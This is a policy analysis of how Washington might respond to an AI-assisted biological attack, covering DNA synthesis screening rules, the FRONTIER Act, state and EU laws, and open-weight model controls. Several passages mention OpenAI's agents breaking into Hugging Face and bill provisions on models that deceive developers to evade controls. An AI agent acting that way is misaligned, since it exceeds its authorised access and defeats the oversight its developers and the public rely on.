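Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in July that, without enough expertise in civilian agencies, the government would fall back on the military and intelligence services in an AI crisis. Clayton's appointment is consistent with that warning, although one appointment is little evidence of what the new body will do. They worry that security agencies prefer secrecy and have little experience regulating American companies. After a biological attack, an investigation led by those agencies might withhold the chat logs from outside experts who could judge whether AI had helped.

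### Who acted, and with what powers

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Measure | Power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department | License for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Export control law | 18 days |
| August | OpenAI | Pause in part of its training | Its own decision | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Wider pause covering its most capable models | Its own decision | Until it trusts new safeguards |
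| September | Senator Hawley | Inquiry into the breach | Congressional oversight | No announced end |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Accord on controls and auditing | None that is binding | No announced end |

Companies raised the alarm first in both cases. Amazon brought the flaw in Fable to the government, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Officials therefore depended on firms to tell them what had gone wrong. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that, after what happened to Anthropic, a developer that discovered dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to report them. A biological attack would be harder to keep quiet, but the company that made the model would probably still hold the best evidence of how the attacker had used it.

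The government responded more forcefully to the less harmful event. Anthropic knew of no harm from the flaw in Fable, yet it lost its two best models for more than two weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and no comparable order against OpenAI is publicly known. The reason may be partly practical. In June the government could get a product switched off, while in July OpenAI had already moved to contain the agents by the time it knew what they had done. Export controls are also designed for what a company supplies to foreigners, so they are poorly suited to regulating a test inside its own systems.

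Politics is the other likely reason. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over the military's use of AI. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was an illegal punishment for the company's criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order, but Axios' sources talked about Anthropic's manner almost as much as about its model. Two cases are too few to show how much politics mattered, but a company on bad terms with the White House would probably be treated more harshly after an attack.

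The first step after an AI-assisted biological attack would therefore most likely be quick and target a single company. If early reports named a hosted model, its developer might withdraw it within days, voluntarily or after a letter like Lutnick's. Officials issued the order about 24 hours after Jassy's call, far faster than Congress acted in 2001. A general rule for all developers would take longer, and the accord suggests that this White House would start with a voluntary one.

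Neither episode killed anyone, so they are a limited guide to how Washington would respond to an attack. Trump could refuse to slow AI in September without having to answer victims' families, and even a handful of deaths might make that position much harder to hold. In November, the Government Accountability Office issued a finding on chatbots and attack planning, which was closer to the danger of an actual attack. But an audit is not a focusing event, and the office had to repeat its advice about high-containment laboratories years after first giving it.

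Hacking is also easier to contain than a biological attack. Companies with early access to Mythos could patch their software before anyone attacked it, and a few weeks' lead may have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare. Withdrawing a chatbot after a biological attack might stop the next attacker from using it, but would not help people already exposed.

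## Which rules for DNA suppliers and AI developers would come first?

General rules take longer to make than an order against one company. After a crisis, Congress tends to pass proposals that specialists have already written, so existing drafts are the best guide to what it would do after an AI-assisted biological attack. The most complete drafts cover companies that sell synthetic DNA, while those for AI developers are newer and more disputed. Unpassed bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but sponsors can reintroduce them in the next one.

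### How synthesis screening works

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a supplier as text, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. In synthesis screening, software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier verifies the customer's identity. If the software flags an order, staff look into why the customer wants it, then fill it, refuse it or report it. Screening is meant to block sales of dangerous sequences to people with no legitimate scientific purpose, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

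Whatever a chatbot or biological AI tool produces is only information until somebody turns it into a physical object. Screening takes place at that step, so many biosecurity researchers regard DNA synthesis as the best place to intercept misuse, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

The databases cover only what scientists already know to be dangerous. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that this makes screening less reliable against sequences designed with AI. Regulators have been trying to judge sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble. A federal standard for doing so was due on 13 October 2026, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to apply it.

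American screening of DNA orders was voluntary for most of its history. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe that history in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* as "a progression of reactive steps". Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and some suppliers began checking orders later that decade. The Department of Health and Human Services published its first guidance in 2010. The Biden administration's 2024 framework was the first to require federal grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it.

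### What the November 2026 policy requires

The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027.

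NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* had warned that existing rules did not adequately address them. A machine sold under the new policy must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with a limited exception for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that this requirement does not address machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy those machines back, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

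The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under NSTM-6, NIST will test both suppliers and screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the change was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

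The easiest measures to take after an attack would probably be those that fix these weak points. The White House could bring forward the October 2027 date without asking Congress, and Congress could give NIST more money without designing a new program.

### The gap for private buyers

The policy is enforced through federal grants, so it does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who spend their own money. About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure may understate the problem, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have applied for a grant. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers might screen everyone for convenience, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

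On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, to close the gap. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that it would set up a NIST program to test biosecurity tools and would order a review of gaps in federal oversight. Fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organization, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Both limits are higher than those under the select agent rules.

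A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in 2027. The group wants the bill to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules.

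A statute would also last longer than an executive policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations", and events the next year confirmed the warning. After Executive Order 14292, laboratories and suppliers waited 18 months to learn what would replace the 2024 framework.

Of the screening bills in Congress, H.R. 3029 has advanced furthest and would require the least. It supports voluntary standards, which the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The House passed it in July 2026, and the Senate sent it to committee on 21 July. BillTrack50 lists $5 million a year for NIST to carry it out. An earlier version, introduced in August 2024, lapsed with the previous Congress, so even a bill this modest took nearly two years and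 two attempts to pass the House.

### Why hasn't mandatory screening passed?

Mandatory screening had unusually broad support well before NSTM-6. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter in favor of it, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. The signatories asked Congress to pass uniform screening and record-keeping rules for all manufacturers during that session, and called their alliance "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

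The AI executives' support appears sincere, but it required little of them because they were asking Congress to regulate a different industry. Support from the DNA companies is stronger evidence that the rules are workable, because those companies would have to follow them. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have all endorsed S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. However, they would also benefit if cheaper competitors had to pay for screening too.

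Few people in Congress seem to have treated the bill as urgent. AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists one co-sponsor and no action after its introduction. Two months after the letter, the committee had still not begun amending the text, according to *Why aren't we mandating nucleic acid screening yet?*, a blog post by quintic, a self-described newcomer to policy. The post attributes the delay to the lack of a crisis and calls the bill "practically certain to pass eventually". That seems too confident, since a 2023 bill with similar aims, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, never got beyond a House subcommittee (Congress Docket, 2023).

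Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 between 2022 and early 2026, and they see the increase as a policy window. But the 18 include reports, letters and announcements, and none of the bills among them has become law. Mehta and Hopkins also blame the lack of legislation on how few laws Congress passes and on disputes over which committee should handle a subject. The three current screening bills, for example, went to three different committees. NSTM-6 may have made a law less likely for now by letting legislators think the White House has dealt with the problem.

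S. 3741 would probably get a vote after an attack, even if the attacker never ordered any DNA. Someone who made ricin from castor beans with a chatbot's help would not need a DNA supplier, so the bill would not have stopped them. Legislators might pass it anyway, because it would be a finished biosecurity measure with sponsors in both parties and support from the industry it regulates. In 1996, Congress similarly put new rules on shipping pathogens into a law it passed after a truck bombing.

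### What the drafts would require of AI developers

Legislators who wanted to regulate the chatbot itself would most likely turn to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its 45 sections covered many subjects, including school education and computer security, and Bullock singles out those on catastrophic risk. They would require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and let independent organizations audit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules for the auditors.

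In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought the federal provisions were the best anyone had proposed but opposed the draft as written, because courts might read that phrase broadly enough to strike down many state laws.

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It has not become law. It would place greater duties on larger developers.

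| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish information about its models, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework, register, and pass a yearly outside audit |
| Very large (about five companies) | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also retain a licensed organization for continuing assessment |

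The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including one a company uses only internally. The Secretary would need to find in writing that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90. The government would have to prove its case at a quick hearing. A company that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million for each day it did so.

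These powers would be hard to use after a small biological attack. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The anthrax letters killed or sickened 22 people. After an attack of that size, the Secretary could act only by arguing that the same model was about to help someone cause much greater harm.

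The reporting duty has a similar gap. Three of the four kinds of incident a developer would have to report don't require harm: unauthorized access to a model's parameters, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and a loss of control over a model. A poisoner who asks a chatbot for help causes none of these. The fourth kind requires harm, so the bill might not require a developer to report a plot it discovered in its chat logs before anyone was hurt. Many biological AI tools probably fall outside the bill, because training them takes much less computing power than training the leading chatbots.

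The bill would also limit the executive branch by making the Secretary's new power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A process with hearings and deadlines would replace letters like the one that stopped Fable in June. Companies might prefer that process, but a White House that wanted to act within hours of an attack might not.

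### A bill that only looks like a response

An incident can easily get credit for a law that was already on its way. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But they had published a discussion draft seven weeks earlier, after months of negotiation. The draft also predates the order against Fable.

An earlier alarm does seem to have mattered. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner for his proposal, and Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April persuaded her to join him. The announcement showed what a model could do, when no one had yet suffered harm from it.

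Between June and July, the sponsors cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, narrowed the text's limits on state law and added the power to suspend a model. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July, which may have influenced the shorter deadline. The June order against Fable is a more plausible influence on the power to suspend, because it had just shown that the government was improvising with export law. Neither link is proven. After a biological attack, legislators would probably make changes of this size to an existing text and keep most of it.

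### The states

States have already passed some of the rules that Congress is considering. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits.

These laws give developers a lot of discretion. Bullock notes that xAI meets California's requirements with a document that describes its precautions only in general terms. In Illinois, AI companies would choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no state agency clear authority to set detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal department could write and enforce stricter standards, but the FRONTIER Act would replace all three state laws on reporting, audits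 and publication, so a weak federal program could leave the country with less oversight than before.

State legislators are also considering rules for DNA suppliers. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would require suppliers to screen orders, and New York has a bill on the same subject. If an attack happened in one of those states, its legislature could act before Congress did. Suppliers might then ask for a federal law, since most would rather follow one set of rules than several.

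### Testing, verified users and liability

Independent testing of AI models for biological dangers could start quickly, because the federal government already has a voluntary program that tests them for hacking ability. The executive order of 2 June put that program, which Bullock describes, under the National Security Agency. A president could extend it to biology with another order, and few developers would want to refuse in the weeks after an attack. Making the tests compulsory would be harder, because officials would have to decide what counts as a failing result. The 2025 laboratory trial suggested that a model that answers written questions well may not help a beginner do the laboratory work.

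Developers could also restrict advanced biological help to verified users. NSTM-6 similarly calls for DNA suppliers to know who their customers are. Anthropic already gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Identity checks might have exposed some of the scientists who used resellers to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but an insider with a real university job would pass. Students and small foreign laboratories would have the most trouble proving who they were. The FRONTIER Act does not require such checks, so companies would probably introduce them before Congress required them.

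Victims could sue a developer under existing law. They would have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and the developer would answer that the attacker could have found the same information through a web search. This dispute about uplift could take years to resolve. Congress could make such cases easier to win, or it could protect developers that had passed an audit. Newsroom America (2026) carried a notice on 23 November about a White House task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. Nothing comparable is ready for biological attacks, so a liability law would probably come later than screening.

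### Objections to the rules

Scientists who remember what happened after 2001 have reason to worry about the burden of new rules. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes NSTM-6, expects it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers. But *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an analysis for the United Kingdom that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and predicts a similar result in the United States. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for screening rules. Any such estimate also depends heavily on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows.

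A better reason to expect a modest burden is that screening affects a purchase, while the select agent rules affect nearly everything a laboratory does with a pathogen. A researcher whose order raises no flag should barely notice the screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio sets a goal for 2030 of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers.

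Regulation can also protect established companies from competition. Mehta and Hopkins raise this risk for DNA suppliers, because large firms can more easily afford compliance staff. They suggest that small suppliers could buy screening from specialist companies that meet public NIST standards, and some screening software is already free. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the five or so biggest AI developers, so the usual objection is weaker there. The independence of auditors is a greater concern, because developers will be their main source of income. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report on this every year.

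The Constitution limits rules for AI more than rules for DNA. A developer could argue that forcing it to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. Supporters could reply that the government already makes companies in other industries disclose facts about their products, and it is unclear how courts would rule. Limits on what a chatbot may tell an adult about biology would be even harder to defend, because much of the same information is in published papers. Synthesis screening mostly avoids free-speech challenges because it regulates the sale of a physical product.

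A law passed in haste would be more likely to lose in court. The FRONTIER Act does not say what should happen to its limits on state law if a court strikes down the federal duties. States could then be barred from regulating a subject that no federal rule covers. Adding one sentence would fix this, but legislators passing a bill within weeks of an attack could easily overlook the gap.

### Powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

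The European Union is ahead of the United States in regulating AI developers and may soon be ahead in regulating DNA suppliers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. After an attack, the Commission could use those powers, while American officials would have to rely on export law or wait for Congress to act.

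The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins report that fines could reach 5% of global revenue and that adoption is expected in 2027. The proposal covers private buyers, whom NSTM-6 leaves out.

The United Kingdom relies more on cooperation. It published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers do not have to follow it. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers, and the country has no general law on frontier AI like the EU's. British ministers would therefore face much the same choice as Congress, between asking companies to do more and passing new laws.

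American rules could still have a wide effect abroad. More than 700 known suppliers make synthetic DNA worldwide, and only a small fraction publicly show that they screen, though some of the others may screen without saying so, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. If foreign suppliers had to screen to sell to these customers, a domestic law might reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

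### The likely order

The times below are estimates based on how far each text had advanced by December 2026 and how quickly the federal government acted in earlier cases. They assume an attack that kills a few people and wide reporting that a chatbot played a role.

| Measure | Who would act | What already exists | Likely time after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deadlines under NSTM-6 | White House | A policy taking effect in stages | Weeks |
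| Voluntary biological testing of AI models | White House and developers | A federal testing program for hacking | Weeks |
| Mandatory screening for all DNA buyers | Congress, then the Commerce Department | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Months for the law, about another year for the rules |
| Incident reports, audits and a power to suspend models | Congress | The FRONTIER Act and three state laws | Many months, possibly never |
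| New liability rules | Congress or the courts | Ordinary lawsuits | Years |

Screening is ahead of the AI bills mainly because fewer people object to it. The FRONTIER Act would face objections over state powers, free speech and the president's authority, and Trump had promised as recently as September never to stifle AI. This opposition could weaken quickly if the attacker's chatbot transcript appeared on the news. Even then, legislators might pass only the parts that companies already accept, such as incident reporting, and leave the power to suspend models for later.

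The change of Congress in January 2027 need not delay these bills much, because sponsors could reintroduce all of them within days. Writing the rules would take much longer. President Bush signed the select agent law eight months after the anthrax letters, and its rules took effect eight months after that. If a screening law with a one-year deadline for rules were signed as quickly, it would produce them about 20 months after an attack.

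## What would happen to open-weight models?

Suspension orders and account closures work only while a company controls access to its model, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights. After an attack, the US government could probably delay or prevent some new American open-weight releases, but it could do very little about models already in circulation or new ones from China.

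### American policy up to December 2026

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restrictions "at this time" on publishing the weights (trained parameters) of powerful models. It recommended that the government watch for risks and keep the ability to respond quickly. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after models with dangerous abilities had already been released.

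The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models for their "geostrategic value", since businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards, FedScoop reported. Some officials already worried that China was benefiting from what American developers shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

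The worry grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that shook investors' confidence in the American lead. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials discussed purchasing restrictions and security warnings, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning them all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

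The companies in this dispute have a commercial stake in its outcome. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI face price pressure from those models. According to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed an open letter opposing regulation of open weights.

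On 4 August White House officials told the leading American companies that the new voluntary testing program would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models were exempt too, although officials might review one later if its abilities increased sharply. The American exemption matters more, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway, and American models are the only open-weight models that the government could test in time to stop their release.

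Congress has focused on who uses Chinese models. One bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). A joint report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies. No general federal rule stops a private citizen from downloading a Chinese model, or an American company from publishing its own.

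### Weights compared with select agents

Legislators who remember the anthrax letters might want to treat dangerous models the way select agents are treated, with registered holders, background checks and inspections, but those rules would be hard to apply to models.

| | Select agents | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Requires live material, equipment and some skill | Requires a computer with enough storage |
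| Registration | A few hundred laboratories (386 in 2009) | No list of who has a copy |
| Recall | Laboratories can destroy or surrender their stocks | The developer cannot reach the copies |
| Tracing | Genetic comparison can narrow down the source | Users can alter and rename a copy |
| New releases | New agents are rare, and officials can add them to a list | New models appear every few months, in several countries |

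Registration works for select agents such as anthrax partly because few people have any reason to keep them, whereas ordinary businesses use open-weight models. Airbnb has built models from the Chinese company Alibaba into its customer support, and the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, built their main model on one from Moonshot. Companies could break a law against possessing a particular model without knowing they have it, because a supplier may have renamed the model and put it inside another product.

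The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with Huawei. American telephone carriers kept buying the company's equipment after a warning from Congress in 2012, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. But an inspector can find a radio on a cell tower, while even a complete inventory of corporate software would not show which models a would-be attacker had on a laptop.

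Model weights are easier to control than biological agents until they are published. Anthrax occurs in soil and castor beans grow in gardens, whereas a leading AI model exists only because a company spent heavily on chips and training, and its weights stay on the company's servers until the company publishes them. Rules are therefore much more likely to work if they apply before publication than after.

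### The measures Washington could try

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | American developers | A voluntary federal program now; a compulsory one would need Congress |
| A ban on publishing models above a set capability | American developers | New law |
| Takedown duties | Hosting sites and cloud companies | New law, though sites could act on a request |
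| Export controls on weights | American developers and hosts | Existing export law, if Commerce dropped its exemption for published material |
| Bans on foreign models | Federal agencies and contractors first | Purchasing rules; a wider ban would need other powers |
| Liability for harm | Developers with assets in the United States | State courts, or a new federal law |
| Filtering of training data | American developers | Voluntary, or new law |
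| Limits on biological AI tools and data | Universities, research institutes, companies | Grant conditions; Congress for those without federal money |

The White House could end the testing exemption for American open models within weeks. Testers would have to judge these models more strictly than hosted ones, which can pass partly because of filters their providers operate. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so testers would need to measure what it can do without them. The House Homeland Security Committee says the computing needed to remove them costs a few thousand dollars. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that few open models would be cleared under such testing. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to prepare suitable tests now, because officials cannot invent them during a crisis. If the program were voluntary, a developer could still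 publish a model after a bad result.

Under a binding capability threshold, a developer whose model exceeded it could still offer the model through its own service but could not publish the weights. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a law could stop an American release entirely, but someone would have to set the threshold. The 2025 laboratory trial suggested that a threshold based on written tests could block models that would not have helped an attacker. A threshold based on laboratory trials would be more informative but could take months to apply to each model.

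The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using risk evaluations to increase open releases. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, they would get one in exchange for publishing capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would work only if some models were both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that the range of such models may be narrow.

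Laws requiring sites to take models down would be the most visible response and one of the weakest. If an attacker had used a particular model, a site such as Hugging Face would probably remove it when officials asked, before any law required it. Removal would make the model harder for casual users to get, but anyone who already had a copy would keep it, and foreign sites could continue to offer it. A site can automatically recognize an exact copy of a file, but someone would have to investigate each altered version.

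Export controls suit published weights even less than they suited Fable in June. A file on a public website is available to foreigners everywhere, so a developer could comply only by checking who was downloading it. Just Security warns that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Computer chips are one such chokepoint, and on 16 November the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). That restriction could slow the training of future models but has no effect on finished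 ones.

A ban on Chinese models would be politically easier than a restriction on American ones. It could protect government data and reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, which are the main aims of the House recommendations. But it would hardly affect a biological attacker, who could use the models without a federal contract. Sanctions on the developer would have little effect either, because a sanctioned company can still publish models. The Chinese company Zhipu was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties, when it published the open model that most alarmed the House committees in 2026.

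Liability would work more slowly, by making American developers afraid to publish. Victims would have trouble winning lawsuits because the developer gave the model away and somebody else may have removed its safeguards. The Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which could make these lawsuits easier to win. Large companies might keep their models closed, and a university that could not take the legal risk might withhold even a harmless model. Chinese developers with no American assets could ignore a judgment.

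Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before training a model. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because removing the refusals does not supply the missing knowledge. But a user with the right data can supply it through further training. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that users had already restored viral data that the developers of Evo, a biological AI tool, had left out. Filtering is therefore a greater obstacle to a beginner than to a specialist. It would also make the model less useful to people who study the same viruses to treat them.

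### Biological AI tools and their data

Most AI bills target companies like OpenAI, but a nonprofit institute, a university and a chip designer built Evo 2, the successor to Evo. They trained it on more than 128,000 genomes, and researchers use it to design genetic sequences and predict which mutations cause disease. It reportedly predicts the effects of mutations in one breast cancer gene with 90% accuracy. CSIS notes that the Evo models are among the few biological AI tools with any safeguards, and recommends that CAISI test the most advanced of these tools, including those with no commercial purpose.

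Grant conditions, which already govern where researchers buy DNA, would be the natural way to require testing of new tools before publication. The White House could impose this requirement on federally funded scientists without a new law. The requirement would not cover private companies or foreign laboratories.

Limits on public data would do little because genetic sequences, like released model weights, can't be recalled once many people have copies. Scientists have shared sequences publicly for decades, and many institutions hold them. A rule for unpublished results could do more. Officials might let vetted researchers use new experimental data on the most dangerous viruses without putting it in a public database. This would make work harder for people who design vaccines and for small laboratories that depend on free data.

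The most likely first attack would use a crude toxin. Someone making one has no use for a tool that designs genomes, so measures aimed at such tools would do little to prevent it. Legislators might still adopt them after an attack, because both problems are called "biological" and the people affected are fewer and less powerful than the technology companies.

### How soon a blocked capability would return

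A restriction on American model weights is effective only until someone abroad publishes an equally capable model. The best 2026 evidence on how long that takes comes from hacking. In September, about five months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos at building complete software exploits, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

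The committees conclude that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The comparison with Mythos also comes from a competitor of Zhipu. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, a weaker claim than equality with Mythos. In July, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking tests. That finding is compatible with the Mythos comparison, which used an American model from April rather than the best available in July.

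Biological capabilities could take longer to reproduce than hacking ones. A developer can check an attack on software by running it, and use the result to train the next model, but checking biological advice may take weeks in a laboratory. However, Chinese companies can read the same scientific papers as American ones. A reasonable guess is that a blocked biological capability would reappear in a Chinese open model in five months to a year, but this estimate is based on hacking and could easily be wrong.

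If the United States banned only the publication of a model's weights, Chinese companies could still question the hosted version and train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. Withdrawing the hosted version as well would end Chinese companies' access to those answers, along with everyone else's. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation in October.

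The Chinese government could also lengthen the delay. It has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, and it might want to keep a dangerous biological model off the open internet for its own security.

A five-month delay has some value. If Washington blocked one model in December 2026, an equivalent might appear in May 2027, still five months before the new DNA screening policy takes full effect. But if the government blocked each new generation of models, each dangerous ability would reach the public about five months later. Defenders with access to the hosted version could use that time to test the model and warn DNA suppliers, but not to develop a vaccine.

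### The case for restriction

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that a government can reverse a decision to block a release but not a decision to permit one. Delaying a useful model loses money and some research time, while a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, so even a small chance of contributing to those deaths could outweigh a large and certain benefit.

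Monitoring does not solve the problem if the first clear evidence of danger is an attack, because many people would already have the open-weight model by then, including anyone inspired to imitate the attacker. The provider of a hosted model could at least look for similar requests from other users.

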